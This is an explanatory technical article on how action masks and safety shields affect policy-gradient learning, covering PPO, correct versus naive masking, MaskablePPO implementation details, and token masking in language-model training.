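# How Action Masks and Safety Shields Change Policy-Gradient Learning

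## What do action masks and shields do to a learning agent?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. An agent that explores freely will try moves that break the rules of a game or would wreck a robot. Engineers have two common ways to prevent this. An action mask removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. A shield, also called a safety filter, lets the agent choose and then replaces a forbidden action with an allowed one. Both methods change which actions reach the environment, and they therefore change what the agent learns, because it learns only from the consequences of those actions.

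### Returns, policies and the policy gradient

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step t the environment is in a state sₜ and the agent takes an action aₜ. The agent then receives a reward rₜ, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on sₜ and aₜ. A sequence of such steps is a trajectory. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the return from step t as the sum of the rewards still to come, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

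Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps ahead adds about 0.86 to the return. The value V(s) of a state s is the expected return from s under the agent's current policy.

A policy is the rule that gives each action a probability π(a|s) in each state. Where the list of actions is finite, the policy is usually a neural network that outputs one raw score per action, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits lᵢ into probabilities:

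π(aᵢ|s) = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

Policy-gradient methods change the network's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return J. The basic estimate of that direction is

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) · Gₜ ]

where E is an average over trajectories that the policy itself produced. In practice the program runs the policy, looks at which action came up, and pushes that action's log-probability up in proportion to the return that followed.

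*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) works through a toy example with a single decision, four actions, equal logits and a reward of +1 for every action. The softmax gives each action a probability of 0.25. If the agent samples the first action, the gradient with respect to the four logits is [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25]. The entry for the sampled action is one minus its probability, and the entry for each other action is the negative of its probability, so a single sample changes all four logits, including those of the three actions the agent did not take.

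In the toy case, all four actions are equally good, so there is nothing to learn, yet the estimate still pushes the policy towards whichever action was sampled. These pushes cancel over many samples but add noise over a few. The usual remedy is to subtract from the return a baseline, a number that may depend on the state but not on the action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that this lowers the variance of the estimate and leaves it unbiased. There is no bias because probabilities sum to one, so the average of ∇log π(a|s) over the policy's own actions is zero, and it remains zero when multiplied by the baseline. This argument requires the actions to come from the same distribution whose logarithm appears in the formula.

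With V(s) as the baseline, the gradient is multiplied by the advantage, Aₜ = Gₜ − V(sₜ), which measures how much better the return was than expected. In the toy case the advantage is zero, as it should be. V isn't known in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns it by regression on the sampled returns, and the policy network, the actor, uses the critic's estimates. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) also distinguishes on-policy methods, which estimate the gradient from experience collected by the current policy, from off-policy methods, which reuse old experience stored in a replay buffer. Off-policy methods need less data, while on-policy methods such as the estimate above depend more heavily on the actions having come from the current policy.

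Huang and Ontañón train their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. PPO is on-policy but squeezes more out of each batch. It collects data with the current policy and then takes several gradient steps on the same data, although after the first step the policy has already moved. To correct for this it weights each sample by a probability ratio:

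ρₜ = π_new(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ)

It then maximises the average of min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Aₜ), where the clip function keeps the ratio between 1−ε and 1+ε. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a good action is 1.2 times as likely as before, or a bad one 0.8 times as likely. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, this version averaged 0.82, and a version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39.

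Clipping removes an incentive for large policy changes but does not prevent them. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that both the ratio and the overall distance between the old and new policies can still grow. The common measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under the old policy of log(π_old/π_new). *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that a small value means the two policies are similar, while a large one means the action probabilities have changed a lot. In Schulman and colleagues' example of a first update on a hopping robot, the divergence was about 0.02.

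For every step, PPO needs a record of the action and the probability it had when the agent sampled it. Masks and shields interfere with these two values.

### Masks

Let Z(s) be the valid mass, the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to permitted actions in state s. The masked policy is then

π′(a|s) = π(a|s) / Z(s) if a is permitted in s, and 0 otherwise.

Programmers usually overwrite the logits of forbidden actions with a huge negative number, such as −10⁸, before the softmax, which gives the same probabilities as carrying out the division. If the third action in the toy case is forbidden, Z is 0.75 and the other three probabilities rise from 0.25 to 0.33. The gradient after drawing the first action becomes [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33]. Because the gradient for the forbidden action's logit is zero, the network gets no direct signal about that action in that state. Huang and Ontañón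 prove that the resulting update is a valid policy gradient for π′.

When Z, the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to permitted actions, is near 1, the mask changes almost nothing. At Z = 0.01, it multiplies every permitted action's probability by 100. The formula is undefined only in states where no action is permitted, so the designer has to supply another rule for them. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) uses the same renormalised policy and switches to a default policy in such states.

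Classical theory allows each state its own set of actions, but the notation is clumsy. Programmers instead keep a single list of actions for all states and mark the entries that do not apply. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) attributes this practice to hardware, since graphics processors are fast when they apply one operation to one array of fixed shape. The paper also warns that marking can require a lot of computation. In civil engineering, where an action is a refinement of a design, checking whether one action is permissible may take extensive simulation.

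Large video games made action masking common. OpenAI's system for the team game Dota 2 chose a primary action, such as attacking, moving or casting a spell, along with three parameters: a delay, a target unit and a position offset. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an upper limit of 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 combinations. In two games against the professional team OG, the average number of available actions ranged from 8,000 to 80,000 depending on the character, and only 8.1 primary actions were available at a typical step. Simple hand-written filters removed unavailable actions by checking, for instance, whether a spell was still recharging or a valid target was nearby. Some impossible combinations still got through, and the game treated them as doing nothing. The developers also applied masking during the update. When a primary action didn't use a parameter,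 they left that parameter out of the gradient because it would have contributed only noise.

### Shields

Shielding came from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of systems. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield before training from a safety requirement written in temporal logic and a coarse model of the environment. They combine the two into a game between the agent and an adversarial environment. The shield allows exactly those actions after which the agent can still avoid violating the requirement, whatever the environment does.

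The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between one and two litres a second, up to one litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep any new setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Opening it at 95 would do no harm in the first second, but the valve would have to stay open for two more, and three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add six litres and overflow the tank.

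Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield in one of two positions. A preemptive shield comes before the agent and provides the list of safe actions, so it functions as a mask. A post-posed shield sits between the agent and the environment, passes safe actions through and overrides the rest. The proposed action is the one the policy chose, and the executed action is the one the environment receives. From here on, an unqualified "shield" means the post-posed kind.

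When a shield overrides an action, it must choose a substitute. Alshiekh and colleagues use an arbitrary but fixed safe action for each situation, or let the agent rank several actions and take the highest-ranked safe one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) divides the options into action replacement and action projection. In action replacement, the substitute is either a random safe action or the output of a failsafe controller, and need not be related to the action the agent proposed. If computing the whole set of safe actions takes too long, only the failsafe controller is feasible. In action projection, the shield solves a small optimisation problem to find the safe action closest to the proposal, then executes it. This suits continuous actions such as a steering angle or a motor torque, but it requires a measure of distance between actions,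 which a list like "attack, buy, retreat" may not have.

A made-up example shows how much these devices differ. A delivery robot in a corridor can drive at 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres per second, and 3 is unsafe in its current state. Its policy gives the four speeds probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.40, so the valid mass is 0.60. The table gives the probability that each speed is then executed.

| Speed (m/s) | Policy alone | Mask | Random replacement | Fixed fallback (stop) | Projection |
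|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average speed | 2.15 | 1.58 | 1.35 | 0.95 | 1.75 |

The network is the same in every column, but the robot's average speed ranges from 0.95 to 1.75 across the four devices. The mask preserves the relative probabilities of the safe speeds, so speed 2 remains about 2.7 times as likely as speed 1. Random replacement adds 0.13 to the probability of each safe speed, which flattens the distribution and, as Krasowski and colleagues observe, favors exploration over using what the agent has already learned. The fixed fallback stops the robot nearly half the time, though the policy rarely selects that action. Projection moves the unsafe probability to the fastest safe speed. With continuous actions, this creates a spike exactly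 on the boundary of the safe set, and the agent samples the boundary far more often than the interior.

Masks and shields also differ in how they affect learning. With a mask, the probability of every executed action is π/Z, which PPO can store. With a shield, the robot may stand still even though the policy proposed 3. The executed actions then no longer follow the current policy's distribution, which Krasowski and colleagues flag as a possible problem for on-policy methods. The designer must also decide whether to record the proposed action or the executed one.

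### Invalid actions and unsafe actions

The Dota 2 filters and the water-tank shield both forbid actions, but for different reasons. The filters block invalid actions, which the rules of the environment do not allow in the current state. Trying one usually has no effect or wastes a step. The shield blocks unsafe actions, which the agent can carry out but which break a safety requirement, now or later.

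This matters most when somebody removes the mask or shield. A Dota 2 agent without its mask may lose a moment by ordering a hero to cast a spell that is still recharging, while a valve controller without its shield may flood the room. Other settings fall between these in severity. For example, Reboul and colleagues model an invalid action as one that ends the episode with no further reward.

Checking whether an action is legal and checking whether it is safe also require different knowledge. The current state is often enough to determine legality, but determining safety requires a model of what could follow. Verification methods are conservative, so the set of actions that Krasowski and colleagues call provably safe can be smaller than the set of actions that are actually safe. A safety mask may therefore forbid the best action in a state even though it would have done no harm.

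Action masks can block unsafe actions as well as invalid ones, so a mask can also serve as a shield. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that PPO and other popular algorithms now have masked versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes a preemptive shield simple to add. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, build on this in tempestpy, a Python toolkit. For every state and action, it computes a risk, the probability of a safety violation if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. It then gives the learner a Boolean mask, a list of yes-or-no entries, that allows only actions whose risk is below a user-chosen threshold. If every action exceeds the threshold, the mask allows only the least risky one. In their demonstrations, they train the agent with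 MaskablePPO. The toolkit also offers a post-posed shield with a user-chosen fallback. This shield works with any learning algorithm, but Pranger and Könighofer caution that it can bias the learning signal.

In one of their demonstrations, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava. Agents trained with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. An unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

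## Does masking still give a correct policy gradient?

Masking still gives a correct policy gradient, provided the program treats the masked distribution π′ as the policy both when it samples and when it updates. The policy-gradient formula requires that the actions come from the same distribution whose logarithm appears in it. Because a mask changes the distribution from outside the network, the formula applies only if π′ is used in both places. Huang and Ontañón prove in their Proposition 1 that the gradient computed from log π′ is the policy gradient of π′.

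### The proof

The policy gradient theorem applies to any policy whose action probabilities are differentiable in the network's parameters θ, so the proof only has to show that the masked policy π′ is differentiable. In a given state s, the mask leaves the logit lᵢ of a permitted action unchanged and replaces the logit of a forbidden action with a constant M, such as −10⁸. Both operations are differentiable, with derivatives 1 and 0 respectively, and so is the softmax that follows. By the chain rule, π′(a|s) is differentiable in θ for every action and state, and the theorem applies.

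Whether the mask keeps or overwrites a logit depends only on the state, which is why Huang and Ontañón call the mask a state-dependent differentiable function. If it depended on the logits, the function would jump where the mask switched between the two. The proof would not cover a mask that changes with θ, such as one that forbids every action whose current probability is below 1%.

The gradient is correct for the resulting policy as long as M is constant, whatever its size. M has to be hugely negative only to keep the agent from choosing forbidden actions. With M = 0, the gradient would still be correct, but the agent would keep choosing them.

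### The four-action example

In the toy problem with four equal logits, masking the third action changed the gradient for a draw of the first action from [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25] to [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33]. That gradient comes from a single sample, but the proposition concerns the average. We can check the proposition by changing the rewards to 1 for the first action and 0 for the second and fourth. The masked policy's expected return then equals the probability of the first action, 1/3. Differentiating that probability directly gives [0.22, −0.11, 0, −0.11].

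The sampled estimate gives the same result on average. The agent draws the first action a third of the time, and the program then multiplies [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33] by a reward of 1. The other draws earn 0 and contribute nothing, so the average is a third of that vector, or [0.22, −0.11, 0, −0.11].

The third entry is zero in every sample because the third logit does not appear in π′. In a neural network, the weights feeding only that logit therefore get no update from that state. The logit can still drift, because the layers below it change as the network learns about the other actions and because the same weights get updates from states where the action is permitted. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, point out that the shared layers also get no signal for distinguishing states where an action is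 valid from states where it is not. This matters if somebody later removes the mask.

### What the proposition does not cover

Proposition 1 gives the gradient of the return the agent earns with its mask on. It gives no information about the unmasked policy. In the toy problem, raising the third logit from 1 to 10 doesn't change π′, but without the mask the agent would then pick the third action with probability 0.9996.

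The proposition also doesn't show that the mask is right. Suppose the mask blocks the third of four actions, which would earn 5, while the other three each earn 1. The agent never sees the 5. The average update to the other logits is zero because those actions are equally good. Training has converged on a return of 1, and more data or exploration under the same mask won't improve it.

The risk that a mask excludes good actions is small in a video game, where the game's own rules determine the mask. It is greater when the mask encodes a person's judgement. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) applies the same masked gradient to masks that people write from their knowledge of a planning problem. The calculation is the same whether the mask comes from the environment's rules or a planner's rule of thumb, so a mistaken rule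 of thumb can permanently cap the return.

Proposition 1 also assumes that someone can supply the mask. Reboul and colleagues study agents that have to learn it. They criticise methods that treat permissibility and reward as the same kind of signal, because permissibility is deterministic while rewards are noisy. If an action's permissibility in a state never changes, one clear observation is enough to determine it, whereas estimating an average reward takes many.

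A correct gradient does not explain why masking helps. An unmasked agent also follows a correct gradient, that of its own return, even when it wastes most of its steps on invalid actions. Zabounidis and colleagues criticize the existing theory for showing that masking preserves the gradient without explaining why unmasked training fails.

The proof covers finite lists of actions. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) extends masking to continuous actions, where the permitted set is a convex region. It introduces three masks and derives how each changes PPO's gradient. The "ray" and "generator" masks did best on four benchmarks, and the third took longer to compute.

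### Action sets that vary at random

Huang and Ontañón wrote that they knew of no published theoretical justification for masking. A more general result had appeared a year earlier, under a different name, in *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019). That paper considers problems where actions become unavailable at random, for example because a road is closed, a product is out of stock, or a robot's actuator fails. It builds on a model from *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018). In each state s, the environment draws a set α of available actions with probability φ(s, α), and the agent chooses from that set. Chandak and colleagues use a masked softmax as the policy π(a|s, α).

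Chandak and colleagues' Lemma 1 gives the gradient as

∇J = Σₜ Σₛ γᵗ Pr(Sₜ = s) Σ_α φ(s, α) Σ_{a∈α} q(s, a) ∇π(a|s, α)

where q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. To derive it, they write the value of a state as an average over sets and actions and differentiate with the product rule. One term contains ∇π. The other contains the gradient of the next state's value, which they expand in the same way, and so on down the trajectory. The probabilities φ do not depend on θ, so they pass through the derivation untouched. If φ puts probability 1 on a single set in each state, the lemma reduces to the case of an ordinary mask.

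The agent doesn't need to know φ, because the samples already average over it. It also doesn't need a separate state for every combination of state and available set. With 100 products there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, about 10³⁰, which is too many to handle in practice. The lemma does require availability to depend only on the current state. A spell that takes ten seconds to recharge breaks this condition unless the state includes the time remaining.

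Chandak and colleagues also prove convergence, which Proposition 1 does not establish. Under standard smoothness conditions, and with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, the gradient goes to zero with probability one. They argue that because bounded rewards keep J from rising without limit, plain gradient ascent must reach a point where the gradient vanishes. That point may be a poor local optimum. The guarantee doesn't apply directly to PPO, which maximises a clipped objective instead of J and often uses a constant step size.

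The same paper shows that masking is riskier in Q-learning, a different family of methods that estimate the value of each action and normally choose the action with the highest value. Boutilier and colleagues showed that Q-learning is sound with random action sets, but it can fail when different states share parameters. In Chandak and colleagues' counterexample, all rewards are zero, so every value should be zero. The action "right" has value θ₂ in the left state and 2θ₂ in the right state, and θ₂ starts at −5. The program repeatedly learns from one move from the left state to the right state, where only "right" is available. Each update moves θ₂ towards 2θ₂, so θ₂ diverges to minus infinity. If the program ignores the restriction, θ₂ settles at −4, which is finite but still wrong.

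In the experiments, Q-learning did slightly better than the policy-gradient methods on a San Francisco routing task, where each state-action pair had its own parameter. The policy-gradient methods did significantly better on two tasks that needed shared parameters: a maze with 16 unreliable actuators and a recommender with 100 products.

With random action sets, a better baseline can also depend on the set as well as the state. This adds no bias because the masked probabilities sum to one within each set. Chandak and colleagues combine this baseline with the ordinary state value and tune the two weights during training. In the recommender task, the set-dependent baseline received a much larger weight than the state value, because the available profit depends heavily on which products are in stock. In the maze and routing tasks, tuning moved its weight closer to zero.

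### What a PPO implementation has to do

A program can fail to compute the gradient in Proposition 1 in several ways. I use MaskablePPO as an example because its code is public, and Pranger and Könighofer used it in their shielding demonstrations. In the training loop in SB3-Contrib's *Source code for sb3_contrib.ppo_mask.ppo_mask*, the program fetches the current mask from the environment before each action and samples from the masked distribution. It stores the mask in a buffer with the observation, action, reward, critic's value estimate and the action's masked log-probability.

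The buffer must store each sample's mask because PPO reuses the sample many times. By default, MaskablePPO collects 2,048 steps from each copy of the environment, splits them into minibatches of 64 and passes over the data ten times. With one copy, that makes 320 gradient steps per batch. By then the environment is in a later state and can no longer supply the masks for earlier ones. At every gradient step, the program recomputes the logits with the updated network, applies the stored mask and calculates the new log-probability. The probability ratio ρ and the estimate of KL divergence that can stop an update early therefore both compare two masked policies.

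According to a comment in the code, the ratio should be one at the first iteration because the network hasn't changed yet. Checking this can reveal a missing mask. If a program samples the toy problem's first action with the mask but computes the update without it, the first ratio is 0.25/0.33 = 0.75, which is the valid mass Z.

The entropy calculation needs the mask too. Entropy, −Σ π log π, measures how random a policy is, and PPO programs often add a small entropy bonus to the objective to keep the agent exploring. In the toy problem, the entropy is 1.39 over all four actions and 1.10 over the three permitted ones. If the program used the unmasked entropy, the network could increase the bonus by spreading probability over forbidden actions, without making the agent explore more. The forbidden logits would also receive a gradient that Proposition 1 does not contain. SB3-Contrib's *Source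 code for sb3_contrib.common.maskable.policies* applies the mask before computing both the log-probability and the entropy.

PyTorch's *MaskedCategorical*, a ready-made masked distribution, likewise counts only permitted outcomes in the entropy. By default, it gives forbidden actions a log-probability of minus infinity, whereas MaskablePPO gives them a logit of −10⁸. With minus infinity, a program must explicitly leave forbidden actions out of the entropy sum, because zero times infinity is undefined. Finite values can cause numerical problems too. Until April 2026, MaskablePPO could crash on large action spaces when rounding errors kept the probabilities from summing to one, according to SB3-Contrib's *Changelog*.

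The critic needs no mask because it estimates the value of a state, not an action. If the set of available actions varies at random, the critic's estimate is an average over the possible sets. That average is still a valid baseline, though it may be noisier than Chandak and colleagues' alternative.

Masking takes more care when actions have several components. In the small strategy game where Huang and Ontañón ran their experiments, an action has eight components, including the unit to command, the type of action, a direction for each type and a target to attack. They count about 92 million combinations on a 10 × 10 map. Their network outputs only 236 logits because each component has its own group of logits. The program samples each component independently and adds the log-probabilities to get the log-probability of the whole action.

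A separate mask for each action component cannot express every rule. Suppose a player has a worker, which can move, and a base, which can produce workers but cannot move. The masks must permit both units and both action types, so they also permit ordering the base to move. Huang and Ontañón masked only the commanded unit and the attack target, and their agents could still pick wrong parameters for the chosen action type. The gradient is still correct for the resulting policy, but that policy can choose invalid actions. A designer can prevent these invalid actions by sampling the components in sequence and making each mask depend on the earlier choices.

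The theory doesn't cover states with no permitted action, and Chandak and colleagues assume that they never occur. *What modifications do I need to mask the inputs* (rllyryan, 2023) quotes a masking function from MaskablePPO that would replace every logit in such a state with −10⁸. The logits would then be equal, so the softmax would give every forbidden action the same probability. If the function used minus infinity instead, the softmax would divide zero by zero. It is safer to include an action that is always legal, such as waiting, or to end the episode.

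The mask is an optional argument throughout MaskablePPO's policy code. If a caller omits it, the code uses the unmasked distribution without raising an error. SB3-Contrib's *Maskable PPO* warns users to replace the standard evaluation functions with versions that pass the mask. Otherwise, they would be evaluating the unmasked policy instead of the masked one that training optimizes.

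## What goes wrong if the mask is used for sampling but not for the update?

The gradient becomes biased if a program draws each action from the masked policy π′ but computes the update from log π, the log-probability under the unmasked policy. Huang and Ontañón call this naive invalid action masking. Because the actions don't come from the distribution whose logarithm appears in the formula, an extra term enters the gradient. The mistake can't be seen in the agent's behavior, since the agent still never chooses a forbidden action.

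### The extra term

For every permitted action, the unmasked probability is the masked probability times the valid mass Z, so

log π(a|s) = log π′(a|s) + log Z(s)

The naive program takes the gradient of the left-hand side, multiplies it by the return minus a baseline b, and averages over actions drawn from π′. The log π′ part gives the true gradient, by the proof in the previous section. The log Z part is the same for every permitted action, so only the average return matters there, and that average is V(s), the value of the state under the masked policy. In each state, then,

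expected naive update = true gradient + (V(s) − b(s)) ∇log Z(s)

With respect to the logits, ∇log Z is simply π′ − π, the masked probabilities minus the unmasked ones.

The four-action toy problem makes this easy to check. With equal logits, the third action masked and every reward 1, the true gradient is zero. Without a baseline, the naive program gets one of three equally likely samples:

- first action: [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25]
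- second action: [−0.25, 0.75, −0.25, −0.25]
- fourth action: [−0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.75]

Their average is [0.083, 0.083, −0.25, 0.083], which equals π′ − π, since 0.333 − 0.25 = 0.083 and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. A baseline of 1 multiplies every sample by zero and removes the error. A baseline of 1.2, from a critic whose estimate is too high, gives [−0.017, −0.017, 0.05, −0.017] and makes the forbidden action more likely under the unmasked policy.

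In this example the error does not change the masked policy, because the three permitted logits are equal and so rise by the same amount. In general, the logit of a permitted action rises by (V − b)(1 − Z)π′(a), so the action that is already most probable gains the most. For example, the policy of the delivery robot from the first section gives its four speeds probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.40, and the fastest speed is forbidden. If every reward is 1 and there is no baseline, the naive update to the logits is [0.033, 0.10, 0.267, −0.40]. After one step of size 1, Z has risen from 0.60 to 0.73, and the masked probability of driving at speed 2 has risen from 0.67 to 0.71, even though the rewards do not favor that speed.

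An exact baseline would prevent this, but the critic has to learn V and is usually wrong early in training. Many PPO implementations, including the one Huang and Ontañón used, also subtract the batch's average advantage. This doesn't solve the problem, because the error arises separately in each state and ∇log Z points in a different direction in each, so an overestimate in one state does not cancel an underestimate in another.

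*Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives the same extra term in different notation but draws the opposite conclusion. It shows that the naive update equals the gradient of the masked return minus a penalty on the probability of forbidden actions, and therefore calls the naive gradient valid. However, the penalty's weight is the advantage divided by Z, so a negative advantage turns the penalty into a bonus for putting probability on forbidden actions. Because the weight changes sign from sample to sample, it does not define a fixed objective, and the paper's claim that naive masking will not cause instability doesn't follow.

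### Two versions of the mistake in PPO

PPO stores the probability of each sampled action and later divides by it, so a program can leave out the mask in two ways, with different results.

In one version, the program uses unmasked probabilities throughout. Its ratio is

ρ = ρ′ × Z_new / Z_old

where ρ′ is the ratio that a correctly masked program would compute. At the first gradient step, Z has not changed and the ratio is 1, so the check described in the previous section fails to catch this bug. A better test is to look at the gradient of the forbidden logits, which should be zero for every sample.

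The problem starts when Z changes. Suppose Z rises from 0.60 to 0.75 in one state during the passes over a batch, while π′ stays the same. Every ratio in that state becomes 1.25. With ε = 0.2, clipping removes the gradient for actions with positive advantages, because their ratio is above 1.2. Actions with negative advantages keep their gradient, weighted by 1.25, because PPO takes the lower of the clipped and unclipped terms. For the rest of the batch, the agent learns in that state only from actions that did worse than expected, even though its behavior hasn't changed. If Z falls by a quarter instead, the ratio is 0.75 and the agent learns only from actions that did better than expected.

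In the other version, the program stores the masked probability when it samples and recomputes the unmasked one when it updates, so the first ratio is Z instead of 1. For the robot, that ratio is 0.60. This is already below the lower limit of 0.8, so actions with negative advantages contribute no gradient from the start. Actions with positive advantages contribute a gradient with a weight of 0.60. Clipping removes that gradient only when the ratio reaches 1.2, after the action's unmasked probability has doubled. In a correct program, clipping would remove it after a rise of one fifth.

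This also stops the exact baseline from working. A perfect critic makes the positive and negative advantages in a state cancel on average, but here clipping discards the negative ones. The remaining samples push Z up until it reaches about 0.8, where negative advantages start to affect the update again.

The KL divergence estimate also becomes hard to interpret. If the program stores masked probabilities but recomputes unmasked ones, the usual estimate from sampled actions starts at −log Z, or 0.51 for the robot, before the network has changed. If it uses unmasked probabilities throughout, the estimate starts at zero but falls to −0.22 when Z rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and π′ stays the same, even though a true KL divergence is never negative. A program that stops early when the estimate gets too high could therefore stop immediately in the first case and far too late in the second.

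*Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* tests both versions as deliberate algorithms. It presents the one with masked stored probabilities as an off-policy method for training the unmasked policy, and describes its gradient before clipping as unbiased. The method uses importance sampling, which corrects for data from another distribution by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions. This works only if the other distribution gives some probability to every action that matters. A mask gives forbidden actions zero probability, so no weighting can recover the reward the unmasked policy would have received from them.

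### The microRTS experiment

Huang and Ontañón compared correct and naive masking in microRTS, a small real-time strategy game. The agent controls a base and a worker in one corner of the map and has to harvest resources quickly. It earns +1 when the worker picks up a resource and +1 when the worker brings it back to the base. An episode lasts at most 200 steps. They trained agents with PPO for 500,000 steps, using four random seeds on each of four map sizes.

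The mask matters more on larger maps, because one component of the action picks a map cell and usually only two cells contain units the agent can command. A random choice of cell is valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and 0.35% on the largest. In the table, time to solve is the share of training before the average return over ten episodes exceeds 40. The last two columns give the average return at the end of training.

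| Map | Valid random unit choices | Time to solve, masked | Time to solve, naive | Return, masked | Return, naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 8.67% | 11.74% | 40.00 | 59.61 |
| 10 × 10 | 2.0% | 11.13% | 13.97% | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.78% | 11.47% | 30.59% | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.35% | 18.38% | 49.14% | 40.00 | 38.50 |

Naive masking was slower than correct masking on every map, taking about 1.3 times as long on the two small maps and 2.7 times as long on the two large ones. Correct masking also took longer on the large maps, although Huang and Ontañón's text gives its time as roughly 12% of training on all maps.

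The gap comes from what the agents learned after finding their first reward, not from early exploration. Both kinds of agent found that reward within 0.1% of training, or 500 steps, as expected when both sample from a masked policy. The gap grows as the valid share shrinks, which fits the formula, since the extra term is larger when Z is small.

Huang and Ontañón also report that KL divergence was far higher under naive masking than in any of their other runs. They conclude that the policy changed drastically between updates and might do badly on harder tasks. That may be right, but they do not say whether the stored probabilities were masked. If they were, a sampled KL estimate for a uniform policy on the largest map would start at about 5.7, counting only the choice of unit, compared with about 0.02 for Schulman and colleagues' hopping robot. Some of the high KL divergence could then come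 from comparing masked with unmasked probabilities, not from changes in the policy.

Naive masking isn't always worse. On the smallest map, it reached a return of 59.61, while correct masking stopped at 40. The naively masked agents learned to cross the map and harvest the resources on the other side. The extra change in their policy may have helped them explore, but the experiment doesn't test this.

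*Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* reports a second set of runs on the same task and maps, again with four seeds, but with 1,000,000 training steps. Correct masking again solved the maps fastest, in roughly 3% to 7% of training, but its average return was only about 34, compared with almost 40 for both versions with unmasked updates. On the largest map, PPO with unmasked probabilities throughout did best, with a return of 37.2.

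Learning was slower with naive masking in both experiments, but their results for final return conflict. Both used a single harvesting task, few seeds, and a mask that still let some invalid actions through. I consider the slower learning fairly well established for this task and the effect on final return unknown.

### Token masks in language models

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Programs often restrict which tokens can be chosen. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. Grammar-constrained decoding removes tokens that would break a format such as JSON. All three then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, so they are action masks over a vocabulary that can exceed 150,000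 tokens.

(Programs that train tool-using models also "mask" the text a tool returns, meaning that they leave it out of the loss because the model did not write it. That changes which tokens contribute to the gradient. It does not change the distribution from which the model samples, and it is a separate matter.)

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the technical report for a large open model, describes the naive-masking problem in language-model training. DeepSeek used top-p or top-k sampling to keep extremely improbable tokens out of the training data. But the truncated sampler and the full policy then have different sets of actions, which the report says breaks importance sampling and destabilizes training. DeepSeek's remedy, "Keep Sampling Mask", stores the set of allowed tokens at sampling time and applies it to the policy during the update, as MaskablePPO from SB3-Contrib does with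 its stored masks. The report says that combining this method with top-p sampling helped preserve language consistency, but it gives no numbers for the effect.

The correctness proof requires the mask to be a fixed function of the state, but a top-p mask depends on the network's own probabilities. Storing the mask keeps it fixed during the update. The gradient is then correct for that set of tokens, though it doesn't account for the possibility that the update will change which tokens the mask allows.

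#### Why centering the rewards is not enough

DeepSeek trains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method related to PPO that has no critic. GRPO samples several responses to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline, so the advantages in each group sum to zero. This might seem to make the extra term vanish.

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain why subtracting the group average doesn't remove the error. The group average is a single baseline for the whole question, but the error arises at each token. After a promising start to an answer, the expected reward is above the group average, and the extra term pulls the policy toward the sampler. After a mistake, the expected reward is below the average, and the term pushes the policy away from the sampler. Both effects occur even when the next token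 has no effect on the reward. A critic that knew the exact expected reward after every token would remove the error, as in the formula for V − b.

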